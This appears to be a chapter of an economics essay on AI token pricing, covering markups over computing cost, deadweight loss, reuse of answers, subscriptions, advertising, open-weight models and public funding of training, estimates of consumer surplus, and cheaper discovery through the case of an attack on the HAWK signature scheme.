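AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text about three to four characters long. Tokens that a model writes cost more than tokens it reads, which PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) attributes to physics. A model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's September 2026 list price for its Fable 5.1 model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a farmer who sent 2,000 tokens and received a 600-token answer would pay 5 cents.

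Suppose the computing for that answer costs 2 cents. Under the access rule, the best price would be 2 cents, which would turn away only people whose questions are worth less than the computing they use. The other 3 cents of the 5-cent price are a markup that helps pay for training but shuts out people who value the answer at between 2 and 5 cents.

Now suppose people have 1,000 questions, whose answers are worth amounts spread evenly from nothing to 10 cents.

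| Price per answer | Questions asked | Computing cost | Left over for training | Value wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 1,000 | $20 | −$20 | $2.00 |
| 2 cents | 800 | $16 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 cents | 500 | $10 | $15 | $4.50 |
| 6 cents | 400 | $8 | $16 | $8.00 |

At a price of p cents, the waste in cents is 50 × (p − 2)². This is Dupuit's square rule, measured from the computing cost instead of from zero. The rule also applies to prices below that cost. When answers are free, people ask 200 questions that are worth less than the computing they use.

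The 2 cents can also change from hour to hour. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, say that Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and compare it to an airline that pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full. When chips are idle, one more answer costs little more than the electricity. When they are busy, it delays somebody else's answer or forces the company to rent more computing at short notice. An efficient price would therefore be low at quiet times and high at busy ones.

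### Costs and margins in late 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its filing gives total spending on computing but, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain, no revenue or cost per token. Computing took about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third, based on figures from the research firm Sacra. These amounts include training, so serving customers must cost less.

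Outside estimates of gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to generate answers, vary widely. The AI After Hours newsletter article *OpenAI vs Anthropic* gives 40 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI. The economist DeLong reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin rose from about 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year. The investor Tunguz estimates 40 to 50 percent for Anthropic in 2025 and 70 to 80 percent in 2026. The table applies these margins to a 5-cent answer.

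| Estimate | Gross margin | Computing cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (AI After Hours) | 33% | 3.35 cents | 1.65 cents |
| Anthropic (AI After Hours) | 40% | 3 cents | 2 cents |
| Anthropic in 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | Over 70% | Under 1.5 cents | Over 3.5 cents |
| Anthropic in 2026 (Tunguz) | 70–80% | 1–1.5 cents | 3.5–4 cents |

Most of the markup seems to pay for fixed costs. Tunguz thinks training and staff absorb most of it. Anthropic made an operating profit of about 8 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third. The loss came mainly from expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. On these figures, Anthropic's average price is near the break-even price. But the break-even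 price depends partly on how much the company chooses to spend on its next model.

Some other companies may be charging too little. PitchBook's analysts say the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are covering the difference. If so, some of the answers people get are worth less than they cost to produce.

People who cannot afford an answer today may not have to wait long. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls 10- to 13-fold a year. At the slower rate, a 5-cent answer would cost 2 cents in about five months. By then, though, newer models will be able to do more, and some people will be unable to afford those.

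### Writing an answer once

Suppose 1,000 farmers ask a chatbot how to disinfect a flooded well. Generating a separate answer for each farmer costs $20 in computing. Generating one answer costs 2 cents, and publishing it for all of them adds almost nothing.

The AI company has little reason to prefer the published answer, because it would lose $30 of markup. A farmer has little reason to publish it either, since the benefit goes to strangers. Other people can't read an answer given in a private chat, just as they can't read the questions that programmers no longer post on Stack Overflow.

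Reuse has a cost as well. Let c be the cost of generating an answer, n the number of people who could use the same one, and s the cost to each person of finding a stored answer and confirming that it fits. Reuse is cheaper when

c/n + s < c

or, equivalently, when

s < c × (1 − 1/n)

For the flooded wells, reuse saves resources only if s is less than about 2 cents. Four seconds of searching costs that much for a person who values their time at $18 an hour, so searching by hand would cost more than asking the chatbot again. Reuse therefore saves resources mainly when software finds the stored answer.

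If the answer is personal, such as advice based on one farmer's own test results, n is 1 and reuse is never worthwhile. If the answer changes quickly, such as a forecast of the river's height, n includes only the people who ask before the answer goes out of date. Storing people's questions can also expose private information.

An AI company could store common answers and reuse them. If it still charged 5 cents for each, almost the whole price would be markup, and the argument against charging for existing information would apply in full. Companies already pass on some related savings. AllMind charges $10 per million tokens for new text but lists a price of 25 cents per million for text that Fable 5.1 has already processed. A customer who asks repeatedly about the same 20,000-token report would pay 20 cents for the model to process it the first time and half a cent each time after that, although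 the model would still write a new answer to every question.

Publishing also makes it worthwhile to check an answer. If a well inspector charges $10 per check, checking one answer shared by 1,000 farmers costs a cent per farmer. Checking 1,000 separate answers would cost $10,000, so nobody would do it. An error the inspector missed would reach all 1,000 farmers, but separate answers from the same model may well repeat the same mistake.

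### Other ways to pay for training

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic describes its revenue as "primarily consumption-based". Sacra reports that 11,900 large customers supplied 74 percent of revenue over the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. This reliance on large customers probably reduces the waste, because a company that values an answer at several dollars will buy it despite a 3-cent markup. But a software company that builds a product on the model has to pay the markup for every use, which raises the price of the product, as the royalty does for Arrow's pumps.

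**Subscriptions** make each extra question free to the subscriber. In the example, that wastes $2 of value, compared with $4.50 at 5 cents per answer, not counting people whom the subscription fee turns away. Subscriptions lose this advantage when answers take more computing. If each answer cost 5 cents to generate, free use would waste $12.50, which is a good reason to limit subscribers' use. Coase's two-part charge, a flat fee towards training plus 2 cents per answer, would avoid the waste from both overuse and underuse among subscribers.

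**Advertising** also makes questions free, so it encourages the same low-value use. An advertisement that earned 1 cent would not cover the 2 cents of computing. Advertisers are likely to pay much more to appear beside a question about buying a tractor than beside one about a contaminated well. A company that depends on advertisers also has an incentive to favour their products in its answers, and users would find this hard to detect.

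**Open-weight models** are models whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2026 Meta released one with 816 billion parameters that can run on two desktop computers, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). Any company with suitable machines can sell answers from such a model, so competition should push the price down towards the computing cost. If the licence lets anybody use it, the model is a public good in the full sense. Patience argues that open-weight models hold down other companies' prices even if they win few customers. Farmers with 3-cent questions could gain even if they never use one.

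Meta makes no money directly from its open model, as Patience points out. The supply of such models therefore depends on companies that have other reasons to release them, and it could end. Open models also reduce the income that pays for training closed ones. And a developer cannot take back a file that people have copied, so any harm from misuse counts against releasing it.

Zhang and Zhang tried to measure how close five models came to being public goods. The open-weight models Llama and Qwen scored 0.77 and 0.63 out of 1, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT scored between 0.38 and 0.54. The scores give equal weight to congestion, ease of access and effects on society, a choice they admit influences the ranking. Claude scored 0.98 for congestion and Qwen only 0.30, partly because the measure counts how many people used each service. User numbers seem a poor way to judge congestion for a model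 that anyone can run on their own machines.

**Public funding** could pay for training while companies sold answers at the computing cost. In the example, the 3-cent markup raised $15 and wasted $4.50, or 30 cents per dollar raised. Taxes that waste less than this would be a better way to pay for training. The government could buy a model and publish its parameters, much as France bought Daguerre's process, without running a chatbot itself. But it would have to judge which model was worth buying, and if prices keep falling tenfold a year, it would soon have to buy another.

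### How much users gain

The AI figures that Peukert used come from Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied bundling, and the economist Avinash Collis. They put the gain to users in the United States in 2024 at about $97 billion, and the AI revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google there at $7 billion. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes both figures from their article in *The Wall Street Journal*.

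The survey behind the estimate offered each AI user one amount of money, chosen at random, to give up all AI tools for a month. The share who refused each amount shows how many users value the tools at more than that, and adding up over all amounts gives the average value. A slide presentation by Collis sets out the final step:

82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion

The $98 average may be too high for 2024. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same average for July 2025. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median user would have given up AI for 52 cents a month. The $97 billion therefore seems to combine a 2025 value with the number of users in 2024.

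The average also hides large differences between users. In July 2025 half of them would have given up AI for about $3.39 a month, while some refused even the largest offers. Collis found that 12.2 percent of users would refuse $400 a month to give up AI. If those people would also pay $400 a month, a company with no rivals could earn about $48 billion a year from them while excluding nearly everybody else. It is hard to believe that ten million Americans would pay that much. The survey measures what people would accept to lose AI, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

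Later surveys suggest the gain has grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at $172 billion a year in March 2026, with 115 million users and an average value per user of $124.50. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March. AI companies' revenue has grown too. Anthropic earned $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026, more than twice the combined 2024 revenue of all four companies. Much of that money comes from businesses, whose gains the surveys mostly leave out.

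These figures show that users kept most of the value, as one would expect when free versions are common and companies compete on price. They do not show how much value is lost because of AI prices, since the surveys covered only people who already used AI. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) also warns against comparing the $97 billion with national output, which measures production rather than what buyers gain beyond the price.

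### When discovery itself gets cheaper

AI can also reduce the fixed cost of producing new knowledge. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK while working with one researcher. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

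Anyone can now use that finding without repeating the work. If 1,000 organisations had each paid to rediscover it, they would have spent $100 million. Arrow's information paradox would have made the finding hard to sell. Publishing it was also safe because nobody was using HAWK yet. Publishing a similar attack on a system that banks relied on could do great harm, so the marginal cost of one more reader would no longer be close to zero.

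Cheaper discovery weakens the case for exclusive rights. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the report in the thousand-reader example from $2,000 to $200. The break-even price falls from $2.76 to about 20 cents, and the waste at that price from $382 to about $2. But a seller with exclusive rights would still charge $5 and waste $1,250, because the most profitable price does not depend on what the report cost to write. Exclusive rights would therefore do as much harm as before to cover a much smaller cost, which a few readers or a small grant could pay instead.

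Grants may also become easier to set. Wright objected to research contracts because a funder needs to know what the work should cost, and an AI company's bill records that cost precisely. But the bill for one success doesn't include the money spent on attempts that found nothing.

Finding an idea is only part of the cost of knowledge. Let g be the cost of generating one candidate finding, k the cost of checking it, and q the share of candidates that turn out to be right. Then

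cost per correct finding = (g + k) / q

If generating a candidate finding costs $100 (g), checking it costs $500 (k), and one candidate in 100 is right, each correct finding costs $60,000. Even if generating candidates were free, each correct finding would still cost $50,000. Computers can check some results, such as formal mathematical proofs, very cheaply, but checking a claim about the valley's groundwater may still require drilling a well.

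Somebody also has to decide which questions are worth asking. This was easy with HAWK, because it was already a candidate for a national standard, so a weakness in it would matter to many people. Finding an equally clever attack on a method nobody planned to use would have cost as much and helped almost no one.
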